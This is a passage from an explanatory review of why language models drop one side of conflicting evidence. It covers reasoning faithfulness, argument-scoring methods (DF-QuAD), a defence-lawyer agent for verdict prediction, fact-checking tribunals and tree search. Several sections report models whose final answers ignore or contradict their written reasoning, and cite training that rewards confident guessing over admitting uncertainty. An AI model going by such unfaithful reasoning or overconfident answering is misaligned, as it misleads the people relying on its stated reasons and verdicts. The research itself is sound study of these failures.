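Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflicting cues make the first three models rely more on their reasoning. The pattern is less clear for gpt-oss-120b, which changed its answer even more often on two tasks without conflicting cues (35% and 43%). The written reasoning may therefore matter more than usual when evidence is mixed, though most deletions still left the first three models' answers unchanged.

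As with the warehouse file, the model may have used what was deleted even if its answer stayed the same, because the deletion may have changed the answer's probability without moving it across 50%.

A model can also follow its earlier reasoning too closely. When Li and colleagues swapped in new evidence, models that continued from their old chain repeated its conclusion in 66% to 87% of the cases where the two conflicted. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the chain against the evidence did not help. It followed the evidence in 13% of cases with the instruction and 14% without it. When the model reasoned again from the new evidence, with the old chain included as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 87% of cases.

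The models relied mainly on how the chain ended. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy with only the last line was within two percentage points of accuracy with the whole chain. Answering from the concluding line could explain both why a model often gives the same answer after an earlier sentence is removed and why it sticks to that line when the evidence contradicts it.

If so, a model that writes a one-sided conclusion is unlikely to restore the other side in its answer, even with all the evidence still in the prompt. The experiment does not test this directly, because the old chains were faithful to a different version of the passage, whereas a one-sided chain leaves out part of the version the model has.

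### Rewards for a definite answer

For the last explanation, Xu applies an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that standard training and evaluation reward guessing confidently over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 40% chance of being right then scores 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so admitting uncertainty is better.

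Unlike "I don't know", "the evidence conflicts" can be the correct answer and earn full marks. The argument therefore applies to mixed evidence only if training questions seldom had that answer. A model would then have learned that picking a side is usually rewarded, even when it could identify the evidence for both.

This explanation remains untested for mixed evidence, and Xu notes that outsiders cannot observe the incentives in training. It predicts that models will underuse both "conflicting" and "not enough evidence", which is what Xu found. Something else, such as a prior leaning, would have to explain which side a model drops.

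Evidence is mixed on how training affects the link between reasoning and answers. Basu and Chakraborty found that answers depended most on the written reasoning in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Deleting a sentence of reasoning changed o4-mini's answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. But they also cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness made chains of thought 10 to 14 points less faithful to how the model reached its answers.

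### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms could contribute to the same answer. For example, a user's opinion might make the model lean toward one side, the model might then write a one-sided chain of reasoning, and it might answer from the last line of that chain. The table lists, for each explanation, the point at which the evidence would go unused and a test that could distinguish it from the others. A tendency to favour the word "no" could produce the same results as several of these mechanisms, so tests with yes-or-no questions should also include each question in reverse.

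| Explanation | Where the model loses a side | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A prior leaning shapes the reasoning | When searching for evidence or weighing it | The chain omits whichever side contradicts the model's direct answer, and does so less when invented names prevent a prior belief |
| The initial answer persists | Between weighing the evidence and answering | The chain covers both sides, but the final answer matches the direct answer more often than answers from separate chains match one another |
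| The model checks the answer, not the reasons | When weighing the evidence | The model accepts a weak argument for its own answer and rejects an equally weak one for another answer |
| The user's view supplies the leaning | When searching for evidence or weighing it | Reversing the user's view reverses which side the chain omits |
| The answer ignores the reasoning | Between weighing the evidence and answering | Rewriting the chain to support the other side leaves the answer unchanged |
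| The answer follows a one-sided conclusion | When weighing the evidence, with no recovery afterwards | Changing only the last line of the chain changes the answer, while changing the evidence does not |
| Training rewards definite answers | When choosing the final answer | A copy of the model trained with credit for "conflicting" takes sides less often than a copy trained on the same evidence without it |

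## Making the model argue both sides

In Xu's fact-checking experiments, models that had just listed the evidence for and against a claim often gave a verdict that disregarded part of the list. An argumentative language model writes and scores arguments for and against the claim, and a fixed formula calculates the verdict from those scores, so the model cannot list an argument and then disregard it in the verdict. This goes further than the "think in opposites" prompt, which told models to look for counterexamples but let them choose the conclusion.

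### From two arguments to a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. Checking a claim takes four steps:

1. The model writes a short argument supporting the claim and another attacking it. If it finds no valid argument for a side, it can answer "N/A".
2. In a separate prompt, the model scores each argument from 0 to 1 for how accurate and convincing it is.
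3. A formula combines the scores into a strength for the claim.
4. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5, and "false" otherwise.

The claim and the arguments form an argument graph, in which an arrow runs from each argument to whatever it supports or attacks. The claim and each argument have a base score, which is their strength before the formula accounts for the arguments about them. The claim's base score can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true. The graph can have a second layer, with arguments for and against each argument in the first.

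The formula, DF-QuAD, first combines the arguments on each side. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the side's combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if the side has no arguments. Let b be the claim's base score, s the combined support and a the combined attack. The claim's final strength is then

b + (1 − b) × (s − a) if support is at least as strong as attack,

b − b × (a − s) if attack is stronger.

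The claim's score rises from its base score part of the way to 1 if the supporting side is stronger, and falls part of the way to 0 if the attacking side is stronger. If there is a second layer of arguments, the formula first calculates the strength of each first-layer argument in the same way, then scores the claim.

Suppose a model argues for and against the claim that an electrical fault started the warehouse fire. The claim starts at a score of 0.5. For the claim, the model scores the argument from the burned fuse box at 0.6 and the one from the flickering lights at 0.5, which combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Against it, the model scores the argument from the petrol at 0.5 and the one from the untripped breakers at 0.2, which combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

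| Arguments included | Calculation | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) | 0.6 |
| Supporting side only | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Attacking side only | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.2 |

The verdict is "true", although the likelihood ratios used earlier for the same file put the probability of an electrical fault at only 40%. The formula includes all four facts, but the model scored the petrol too low. If it had scored the petrol at 0.8, the combined attack would be 0.84, the claim's strength would be 0.48 and the verdict would be "false".

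A reader can find and correct an error like this because the scores fully determine the verdict. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the model Mixtral gave a fallacious attack a score of 0.9, and the verdict was wrongly "false". Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". Correcting a sentence in a chain of thought, by contrast, may not change the answer.

### Accuracy against a chain of thought

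The original study compared the method with ordinary step-by-step prompting on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, another requires several steps of reasoning and the last comes from medical exams. The study tested eight models, none of them reasoning-tuned. The table shows the accuracy of the two strongest models with one argument per side.

| Model and claims | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model also scores the claim |
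|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the claim started with a score of 0.5, the method did worse than a chain of thought in all 22 comparisons, by 2 to 16 percentage points. When the model also scored the claim, the method did better in 4 comparisons, the same in 1 and worse in 17, though usually only slightly.

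Most of that recovery seems to come from the model's initial answer. Freedman and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in the claim without any arguments. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 79%, 74% and 71% on the three sets, so the arguments added two points on one set and nothing on the others. A confident initial answer is also hard to overturn. If the claim starts at 0.9, the attack has to exceed the support by more than 0.44 to bring it below 0.5. Scoring the claim therefore improves accuracy partly by reintroducing the model's prior leaning, which the arguments were supposed to test.

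The models received no evidence except background information in the medical set, and otherwise relied on what they had learned in training. The results therefore provide little information about whether the method stops a model from ignoring evidence in its prompt.

More elaborate scoring did not help. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model directly for a score with three methods that generate ten samples and measure how much the samples agree. Asking directly gave the highest accuracy in 25 of 36 set-ups and was never significantly worse than the best method. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini, none of which is reasoning-tuned.

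Using several models helped more. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three small open models write up to three arguments each, and GPT-4o mini score them. When GPT-4o mini also scored the claim and the argument graph had two layers, accuracy was 84% on misconceptions, 80% on several-step claims and 73% on medical ones. GPT-4o mini alone reached 80%, 79% and 76% with the better of direct and step-by-step prompting. But letting GPT-4o mini score the claim added about 13 points on average, so much of the accuracy here also came from one model's opinion of the claim. None of these models is reasoning-tuned either.

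Ng and colleagues also tested free debate, in which two of the small models argued opposite sides for three rounds and GPT-4o mini picked the winner. When Llama and Phi debated the misconceptions, accuracy ranged from 59% to 84% depending on which model argued which side and which spoke first. The one-layer graph reached 82% with the same pair. Compared with debate, the graph needed about eight times as much input to GPT-4o mini, because the researchers sent each argument in a separate prompt, but less than half as much output.

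### Training the arguments and adding "uncertain"

The early versions had to call every claim true or false, which is a poor fit for mixed evidence. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) added a third verdict and trained the model for the task. The claim always starts at a strength of 0.5. A final strength of 1/3 or less means "false", 2/3 or more means "true", and anything between means "uncertain". The warehouse claim, at 0.6, would now be uncertain.

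The formula also guides the training of the scorer. Suppose a claim is true and the scores give it a strength of 0.6. The target is 1, so training adjusts the scorer to rate the supporting arguments higher and the attacking ones lower. The target is 0 for a false claim and 0.5 for an uncertain one. The 0.5 target brings the scores for the two sides closer together.

A separate stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the arguments. The model gets 100 points when the final strength falls in the correct range, and fewer points the further it falls outside. For a true claim, the model gets 80 points if the strength is 0.6 and −40 if it is 0.2. This reward doesn't require a good opposing case. If a true claim has a supporting argument scored at 0.8 and no attack, its strength is 0.9 and the model gets 100 points.

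The researchers tested Qwen3-8B but don't report whether extended reasoning was on. One test set, TFU, has 750 claims split evenly among the three verdicts. The other has 1,746 claims from AVeriTeC. The researchers relabelled its "conflicting" claims as "uncertain" and left out those with insufficient evidence. The AVeriTeC figures average the accuracy on each verdict, so guessing would score about 33%.

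| Method | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no further training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on correct labels | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, no further training | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained writer only | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Arguments, best trained scorer on each set | 67.7% | 47.1% |

With a trained scorer, the method did about as well as direct answers, but not clearly better. Its lead on TFU is within the margin of error, and its best result on each set came from a different version of the scorer. Training the writer as well did not improve on the results with the best scorer. With a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, direct answers did better on both sets. The prompt for direct answers asked for a single word, so these results do not compare the method with a prompted chain of thought.

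The better accuracy may not come from better judgement of arguments. Freedman and colleagues checked whether the scores followed the order of sets of arguments that GPT-5 had written from strongest to weakest. Agreement with that order, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for the untrained scorer but only 0.71 for the scorer that did best on TFU. Extra training on ranked arguments raised agreement above 0.9 but lowered accuracy on TFU to 58.4%. A scorer could also learn to recognise the type of claim, because the uncertain claims in TFU come from a collection of debate topics and the others come from a set of factual questions.

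"Uncertain" also covers two different situations. A claim ends up at 0.5 when the evidence conflicts and both sides score 0.9, and when there is hardly any evidence and both sides score 0.1. Readers can tell which applies from the arguments and their scores, but not from the verdict alone. As in the original study, the model saw only the claim, not the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected.

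### A defence lawyer for a one-sided case file

Sometimes the input itself is one-sided. Researchers usually train models to predict criminal verdicts from the description of the facts in a written judgment, and that description tends to follow the prosecution's account. A model could weigh every sentence properly and still lean towards guilt. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to correct this by adding a defence lawyer, played by the same model under a different prompt.

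The procedure follows, in order, the three questions of criminal law in countries such as South Korea and Germany: whether the act met the definition of an offence, whether it was justified, for example by self-defence, and whether the law can hold the person responsible, given factors such as age or insanity. At each stage the model gives an initial judgment. The defence agent then looks for reasonable doubt and quotes the facts that support it, or answers "No Objection". The model then judges the question again, under an instruction to adopt only the defence points that fit the facts. If the result at any stage favours the defendant, the procedure ends in an acquittal.

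In one real case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant, causing a shallow wound. After someone took the knife away, the defendant pinned the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police arrived, and the man died. The model's first judgment was that this was not self-defence, because the danger had passed once the knife was gone. The defence agent's reply cited the man's continued struggling and threats to kill, and the defendant's two calls asking the police to hurry. The model's judgment then changed to self-defence. All these facts were in the original description, but the first judgment had not used the threats or the calls.

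Jeong and Lee tested the procedure on 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, 2,121 of which were acquittals. The comparison method uses the same three questions without a defence agent. A wrongful conviction here means the model answered "guilty" where the court had acquitted, and a wrongful acquittal is the reverse.

| Model | Wrongful convictions, no defence | Wrongful convictions, with defence | Wrongful acquittals, no defence | Wrongful acquittals, with defence |
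|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 58% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 62% | Not reported | Not reported |

Jeong and Lee don't report whether Gemini 2.5 Flash used extended reasoning. The other four models are not reasoning-tuned.

For Qwen and Gemma, the defence cut wrongful convictions sharply and increased wrongful acquittals. For Llama, which had acquitted too readily, it did the opposite. The average of the two error rates fell for all three models (from 47% to 24% for Qwen), so the procedure did more than increase acquittals.

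It is less clear how much of this is due to the defence agent. Jeong and Lee removed only the agent from the procedure and tested Qwen on a benchmark of Chinese cases with artificially created innocent defendants. Wrongful convictions rose from 23% to 39%, but wrongful acquittals fell from 22% to 2%, so the average error was slightly lower without the agent. On a second such benchmark, the average error was about 10 percentage points lower with the agent. Jeong and Lee describe the agent as a counterweight that shifts the verdict, not as an improvement to the reasoning. When a general critic with no duty to defend anyone replaced the agent, the wrongful conviction rate on the first benchmark was 56%.

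Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many defendants are guilty. Suppose courts convict in 950 of 1,000 cases. At Qwen's rates on the Korean judgments, the defence would reduce wrongful convictions from about 42 to 8 and raise wrongful acquittals from about 95 to 297. Jeong and Lee accept more wrongful acquittals because they consider them correctable and wrongful convictions irreversible.

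Of Qwen's 404 wrongful acquittals, 370 came at the first stage. In about 68% of those 370, the model reasoned that the act met the definition of the offence but still gave the label "no". Answers that contradict the reasoning are a known problem, and the extra arguments did not eliminate it. In assault cases, the model often gave too much weight to a claim of self-defence when both people had been fighting.

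On the second benchmark, Qwen averaged 7.2 calls per case with the defence agent and 4 without it. Adding the agent also about tripled the number of tokens processed and increased the time from 3.4 seconds to 6.8. A system in which several copies of the model debated the verdict took 16 seconds.

A defence agent can only point to facts in the description, so if the prosecution's account leaves out an alibi, the defence agent cannot raise it.

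### More roles on the same evidence

Generating extra arguments takes computation that a fact-checking system could instead use to run a larger model or to ask the same model several times. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared these options on 300 AVeriTeC claims, with extended reasoning off throughout. For each claim, every system received the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims, and none could search for more.

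In the Tribunal, the system with several roles, an advocate and a challenger each propose findings for or against the claim, with quotations. A program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it was proposed for, and decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The program admits a finding only if the auditor agrees with the proposer. It returns "supported" or "refuted" if all the admitted findings point one way, and "conflicting" if they point both ways and nothing resolves the conflict. If it admits no finding, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough evidence".

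| System | Correct, of 300 | Conflicting claims correct, of 45 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 7 | 3,754 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, majority of five | 196 | 6 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, Qwen3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 0 | 17,244 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 1 | 3,824 |
| Tribunal, Qwen3.5 27B in every role | 156 | 0 | 16,709 |

Asking the small model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, was the best use of the extra computation. Using the Tribunal as a second opinion worked almost as well. Taking the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the small model's verdict otherwise, got 195 claims right. This used about 21,000 tokens per claim.

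On its own, the small-model Tribunal did worse than the same model asked once, mainly because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single model had judged correctly. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single model's verdicts.

The most important result here is that none of the Tribunal's six versions got any conflicting claims right, even though one role makes a case and another challenges it. Of the 958 verdicts they reached, only two were "conflicting". To return that verdict, the Tribunal has to admit findings on both sides, and it admitted only about half of the proposed findings. If the auditor rejects the weaker side's quotations, the remaining evidence looks one-sided.

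Larger models did worse because they declined to decide more often. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence confirmed the attack and the sentence but referred to the men only as "the pair". Qwen3.5 9B answered "supported", as the annotators had, while Qwen3.5 27B answered that there was not enough evidence because the passage gave no names. The researchers developed the prompts with the smaller model, which may have favoured it. Extended reasoning might also change the ranking.

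### Shared errors, invented objections and decisive facts

When the same model writes and scores both sides, a misconception can produce a bad argument and then a high score for it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier research in which models judging summaries preferred their own. A separate scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes, and a model from a different developer may not. Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Replacing the Qwen auditor with Gemma did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the errors Qwen made on its own.

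The auditor's model still mattered more than the models that proposed the findings. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims. With the same proposers but Qwen auditors of different sizes, they did so on 72% to 75%. Argument scoring may work similarly. If so, improving the scorer would help more than adding better advocates. The training results for Qwen3-8B also suggest this.

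Requiring a case for each side can also produce objections that deserve no weight. The prompts for argumentative models and for the defence agent let the model decline, but a model may rarely do so. In the Tribunal, Qwen3.5 9B proposed at least one finding in every hearing, while the 27B version proposed none in 26 to 30 hearings. When the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages about other claims, the small-model Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of 300 claims. For the claim that a year of being vegan saves 365 animals, both proposers quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365, and the auditor accepted that this refuted the claim.

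A low score limits the damage from such an argument. If the support scores 0.8, an invented attack scored at 0.3 lowers the claim's score from 0.9 to 0.75, which still counts as "true". An attack scored at 0.5 lowers it to 0.65, and a system with three verdicts would answer "uncertain". Making the model argue both sides can therefore create false conflict. Listing the evidence first had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, which gave more false "conflicting" verdicts.

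DF-QuAD also treats every argument on a side as a separate reason. Three copies of an argument scored at 0.5 combine to 0.875, so repeating the electrician's statement would strengthen the case for a wiring fault. Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments with similar meanings, but this lowered accuracy by just under one point on average.

A fixed rule can also make a program disregard decisive evidence. One Tribunal claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In the version with Qwen3.5 27B in every role, both proposers and the auditor agreed that these figures refuted the claim. But the program rejected their finding because a rule required the claim to state the period being compared. All six versions abstained, although three of the models had answered correctly when asked once.

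DF-QuAD has a similar weakness. Suppose security footage shows a man setting light to the petrol in the warehouse, and the model scores that argument at 1. The fuse box and the lights still give a combined support of 0.8, so the claim of an electrical fault falls only to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. With three verdicts, the answer would be "uncertain", although the footage should bring the probability close to zero. A second layer of attacks can correct this. If the footage also attacks the arguments from the fuse box and the lights with a strength of 1, both fall to 0, and so does the claim. But the model has to write those attacks, so it must first infer that the footage explains the fire without an electrical fault.

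## Searching several lines of reasoning

An argument graph can weigh only the arguments a model has written, and a model that reasons in a single chain may write mostly for one side, because each step builds on the text before it. If a model starts the warehouse file with the burned fuse box, it may next look up the building's electrical inspections, which give it more to write about the wiring. It can reconsider, as reasoning-tuned models do when they write "wait", but nothing forces it to, and models often keep their initial answers through the reasoning that follows.

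In tree search, a program keeps several unfinished lines of reasoning, called branches, and decides which one to extend and when to turn back. In a version called tree of thoughts, a model proposes several next steps, a model judges them, and the program keeps the most promising. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo used, also counts how often it has tried each branch so that it can return to neglected ones.

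### Four steps and a selection rule

Take the claim that an electrical fault started the fire, and a tree with one branch for "supported" and one for "refuted". Each round of the search has four steps:

1. **Select.** The program starts at the top of the tree and follows the highest-scoring branches until it reaches a point it can extend.
2. **Expand.** The model proposes a next step from there, such as searching for maintenance records, and the program adds it to the tree.
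3. **Simulate.** The model continues from the new step to a provisional answer, and a scorer rates the result.
4. **Update.** The program adds one visit and the new rating to every branch on the path, which changes their average values.

The usual selection score is

average value + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the total number of visits, n is the number of visits to this branch, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits. The table shows the scores after ten visits.

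| Branch | Visits | Average value | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuted" | 8 | 0.7 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| "Supported" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.57 | 0.71 |

With c = 1, the search returns to "supported" despite its lower average. With c = 0.2, it stays with "refuted", and if the averages didn't change, it would not return until it had made 35 visits. The search therefore revisits the other side only if its settings and scoring favour doing so and it runs long enough.

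Some scoring rules work against the minority side. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a finished line of reasoning +1 if its answer matches the current majority and −1 if it doesn't. If every line on each branch reached that branch's verdict, "refuted" would average +1 and "supported" −1, and c would have to exceed 3.7 for the search to return to "supported". Rewarding agreement makes sense in mathematics, where lines that reach the same answer are often right, but with mixed evidence it penalises the minority side however good its evidence is.

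Visiting a side also doesn't guarantee that it affects the answer. *MCTS-RAG* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) chooses the answer with the highest total reward across all finished lines. If each visit in the example produced one finished line, "refuted" would have a reward of 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 and "supported" 2 × 0.5 = 1, so "refuted" would get 85% of the total. With five visits each, it would get only 58%, so part of its lead in the example would come from the extra visits. The answer could be "conflicting" only if at least one line proposed that verdict.

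### New wording that looks like a new idea

The bonus for rarely visited branches works poorly if several branches express the same idea. In one mathematics example, Zhang and colleagues' search had explored a solution by substitution eight times. It had visited a reworded version of that solution and a different method once each, so the ordinary rule treated them as equally unexplored. In the warehouse case, "the fuse box overheated" and "the wiring failed at the fuse box" could each earn a bonus before the search considered the petrol.

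Zhang and colleagues replaced the visit count with an estimate of how familiar a line of reasoning is, based on the model's internal state. They used reinforcement learning to further train Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, of which only Qwen3-4B was already tuned for reasoning when released. When they used this estimate in both training and testing, average accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 27.8% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.1% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B.

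When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B on questions that required document search, the gains were only about two percentage points. The search trees for these questions averaged 1.82 effective branches at the first level, compared with 4.05 in mathematics. They suggest that the document questions were simpler and had more standard solutions. If trees for mixed evidence are equally narrow, many of them may have no branch for the opposing side.

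### Checking news photos until the evidence is strong enough

*T²Agent* (2025) applies tree search to news items that pair a photo with a caption. Its tree has a branch for each way an item could be fake: false text, a false image, or a mismatch between the two. A model rates each result on the quality of the reasoning and how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

In one example, a photo's caption said Mitt Romney was announcing his running mate in front of the battleship USS Wisconsin. The agent first judged that the photo did not match the caption, because a description of the photo mentioned a stage and a crowd but no ship. That result got a rating of only 0.2, so the search continued. A web search confirmed that the event took place. The agent then asked whether the photo showed any ships, a question whose answer could have overturned the first verdict. The answer was no, and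 the agent returned "mismatch" with a rating of 0.8.

T²Agent was more accurate than MMD-Agent, an earlier system that runs its checks in a fixed order. On 1,000 items, accuracy rose from 62% to 75% with GPT-4o and from 42% to 57% with GPT-4.1 nano, neither of which is reasoning-tuned. With GPT-4.1 nano, tree search alone accounted for 11 of the 14.5 points gained, and extra tools accounted for the rest. The fixed order was a weakness because MMD-Agent's accuracy with GPT-4o ranged from 50% to 62% depending on which check came first. However, the GPT-4o test cost $1,637 with T²Agent, compared with $344 with MMD-Agent.

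The searches were short, averaging 2.28 rounds with GPT-4.1 nano, so the bonus for neglected branches had little time to take effect. T²Agent also stops and returns a verdict of fake if any branch reaches that conclusion with high confidence. The logic is sound, because an item is genuine only if every part of it is, but a confident mistake also ends the search before the other branches can expose it.

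More searching doesn't help if the model misreads what it finds. In another example, a caption described Andy Murray returning a tennis ball, but the photo showed him celebrating with a trophy. The image tool reported the trophy, but the agent took this as support for the caption because both involved a tennis victory, and wrongly declared the item genuine. T²Agent attributes such errors to the limits of individual tools, but here the tool had supplied the opposing evidence.

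*Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design by adding a debate between a sceptic and a supporter after the search. It also scores the search separately on how well it gathers evidence. Half of that score comes from a model's judgement of coherence, and the other half rewards making progress, using different tools and not repeating the same tool. The second half doesn't reward investigating both sides, so a search that used three different tools, all to look for signs of forgery, would still score 0.91 out of 1 on it.

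The debate did not protect the system from misleading evidence. When Sagar and colleagues added the output of a program that detects manipulated images, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 82% to 76%. The program often labeled an image real when the falsehood was in the caption. The researchers do not specify the language model or its reasoning setting in their description of the system.

### Retrieving documents along the way

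At each step in the tree, MCTS-RAG lets the model answer, reason further, split the question into parts, retrieve documents, or summarise what it has found. Hu and colleagues tested it with two small models that are not tuned for reasoning. The table shows accuracy on FoolMeTwice, a set of fact-checking claims that players of a game wrote to fool one another.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
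|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no retrieval | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| Tree search, no retrieval | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| One retrieval, no tree search | 58.4% | 51.5% |
| MCTS-RAG | 68.3% | 74.3% |

Tree search did not help until the model could also retrieve documents. In a separate comparison with Qwen, removing both retrieval actions lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 50.4%. Accuracy was the same after eight rounds of search as after four, but rose to 74.1% after sixteen. Hu and colleagues warn that deep trees take much longer to run, especially with repeated retrieval.

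They also found that the search could amplify an early retrieval error until wrong information dominated the later reasoning and the final answer. The voting rule may contribute to this, because lines of reasoning that start from the same bad document share its mistake but each add their own reward to the total. A mistake from one document can then look as if several independent sources support it.

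In another failure, the model was asked who was US president when the first man landed on the Moon. It retrieved one document about John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech on going to the Moon and another about Richard Nixon's phone call to Neil Armstrong during the landing. The model based its answer, "Kennedy", on the first document, even though the second contained the decisive evidence for Nixon.

### Proposing steps and judging them

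A tree can include the other side only if the model proposes a branch for it. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether better proposals or better judgements matter more, using models that are not reasoning-tuned. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In Knights and Knaves, it must work out which characters always lie. The table shows success rates by the size, in billions of parameters, of the models that proposed and judged the steps.

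| Puzzle | Model proposing steps | Chain of thought | Tree, 8B judge | Tree, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Llama 3 8B | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Game of 24 | Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Knights and Knaves | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7% | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| Knights and Knaves | Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

A larger proposer helped far more than a larger judge. With the small proposer, tree search on the Game of 24 did worse than asking for an answer directly, which succeeded 2.3% of the time.

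The quality of the judge still mattered. When a 2B model judged the large model's proposals in the Game of 24, success fell to 10.8%, about the same as with a chain of thought. Success also rose when Chen and colleagues used more accurate artificial judges, but the 70B model was not a much better judge than the 8B one.

Results from puzzles may not apply to mixed evidence, because good steps are hard to find in the Game of 24, while a case file may already contain both sides. Judging could then matter more, as it did in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking Tribunal. A designer can also create a branch for each verdict at the start instead of relying on the model's proposals, much as T²Agent does for each type of fakery.

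### DeepSeek's attempt to train with tree search

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons. Text offers exponentially more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, which could leave the model stuck on an answer that was better than nearby alternatives but not the best. DeepSeek also found it hard to train the model that scores unfinished reasoning, and without good scores the main model could not keep improving through its own searches.

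These problems concern training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that tree search can still improve answers when a trained scoring model is available. Later researchers have made it work in training too. *DeepSearch* (2025) limits the size of the tree by adding 256 tokens at a time, up to about 64 steps. But the benefit can be small. Zhang and colleagues tested models without search at answer time. Those trained with ordinary tree search scored 22.3% and 53.3% on competition mathematics, compared with 21.6% and 52.0% for the same models trained without it.

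### Accuracy without a measure of balance

None of these studies measured one-sidedness before and after adding search. The papers on T²Agent, MCTS-RAG and Sagar and colleagues' system report accuracy and related scores. Those scores could improve because the model found a missing fact or corrected a calculation, even if it remained just as one-sided.

Mukund, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MARVEL*, came closest by measuring how much of the relevant information reached the answer. Their system answers questions about gravitational-wave detectors using Llama 4 Scout, which is not reasoning-tuned. It searches over sub-questions, discards near-duplicates and records every source in a shared list. Adding tree search raised the coverage score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.61 to 0.66 on research papers and from 0.36 to 0.48 on detector logbooks. But each question had one verifiable answer drawn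 from a single passage, so the missing information did not necessarily conflict with the answer. Mukund and colleagues also warn that their scoring may undervalue "subtle but consequential evidence".

Some newer systems have features that could help with conflicting evidence. *TreeSeeker* (2026) describes each branch in words, including the reliability of its sources and any unresolved conflicts, before deciding whether to continue it. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) shares evidence between branches, so a branch arguing for the wiring could use a document about the petrol from another branch. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a fact-checker to decide when to stop searching and allows "conflicting evidence" as a verdict, but does not use tree search.

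A direct test would give a model the same mixed evidence with and without tree search and check whether each answer acknowledged both sides. *ConflictScore* (2026) offers a way to check this by splitting an answer into individual claims and comparing each claim with every document separately. This takes many comparisons, but the checking model was often less accurate when it saw all the documents at once, because it tended to merge or overlook contradictory details.
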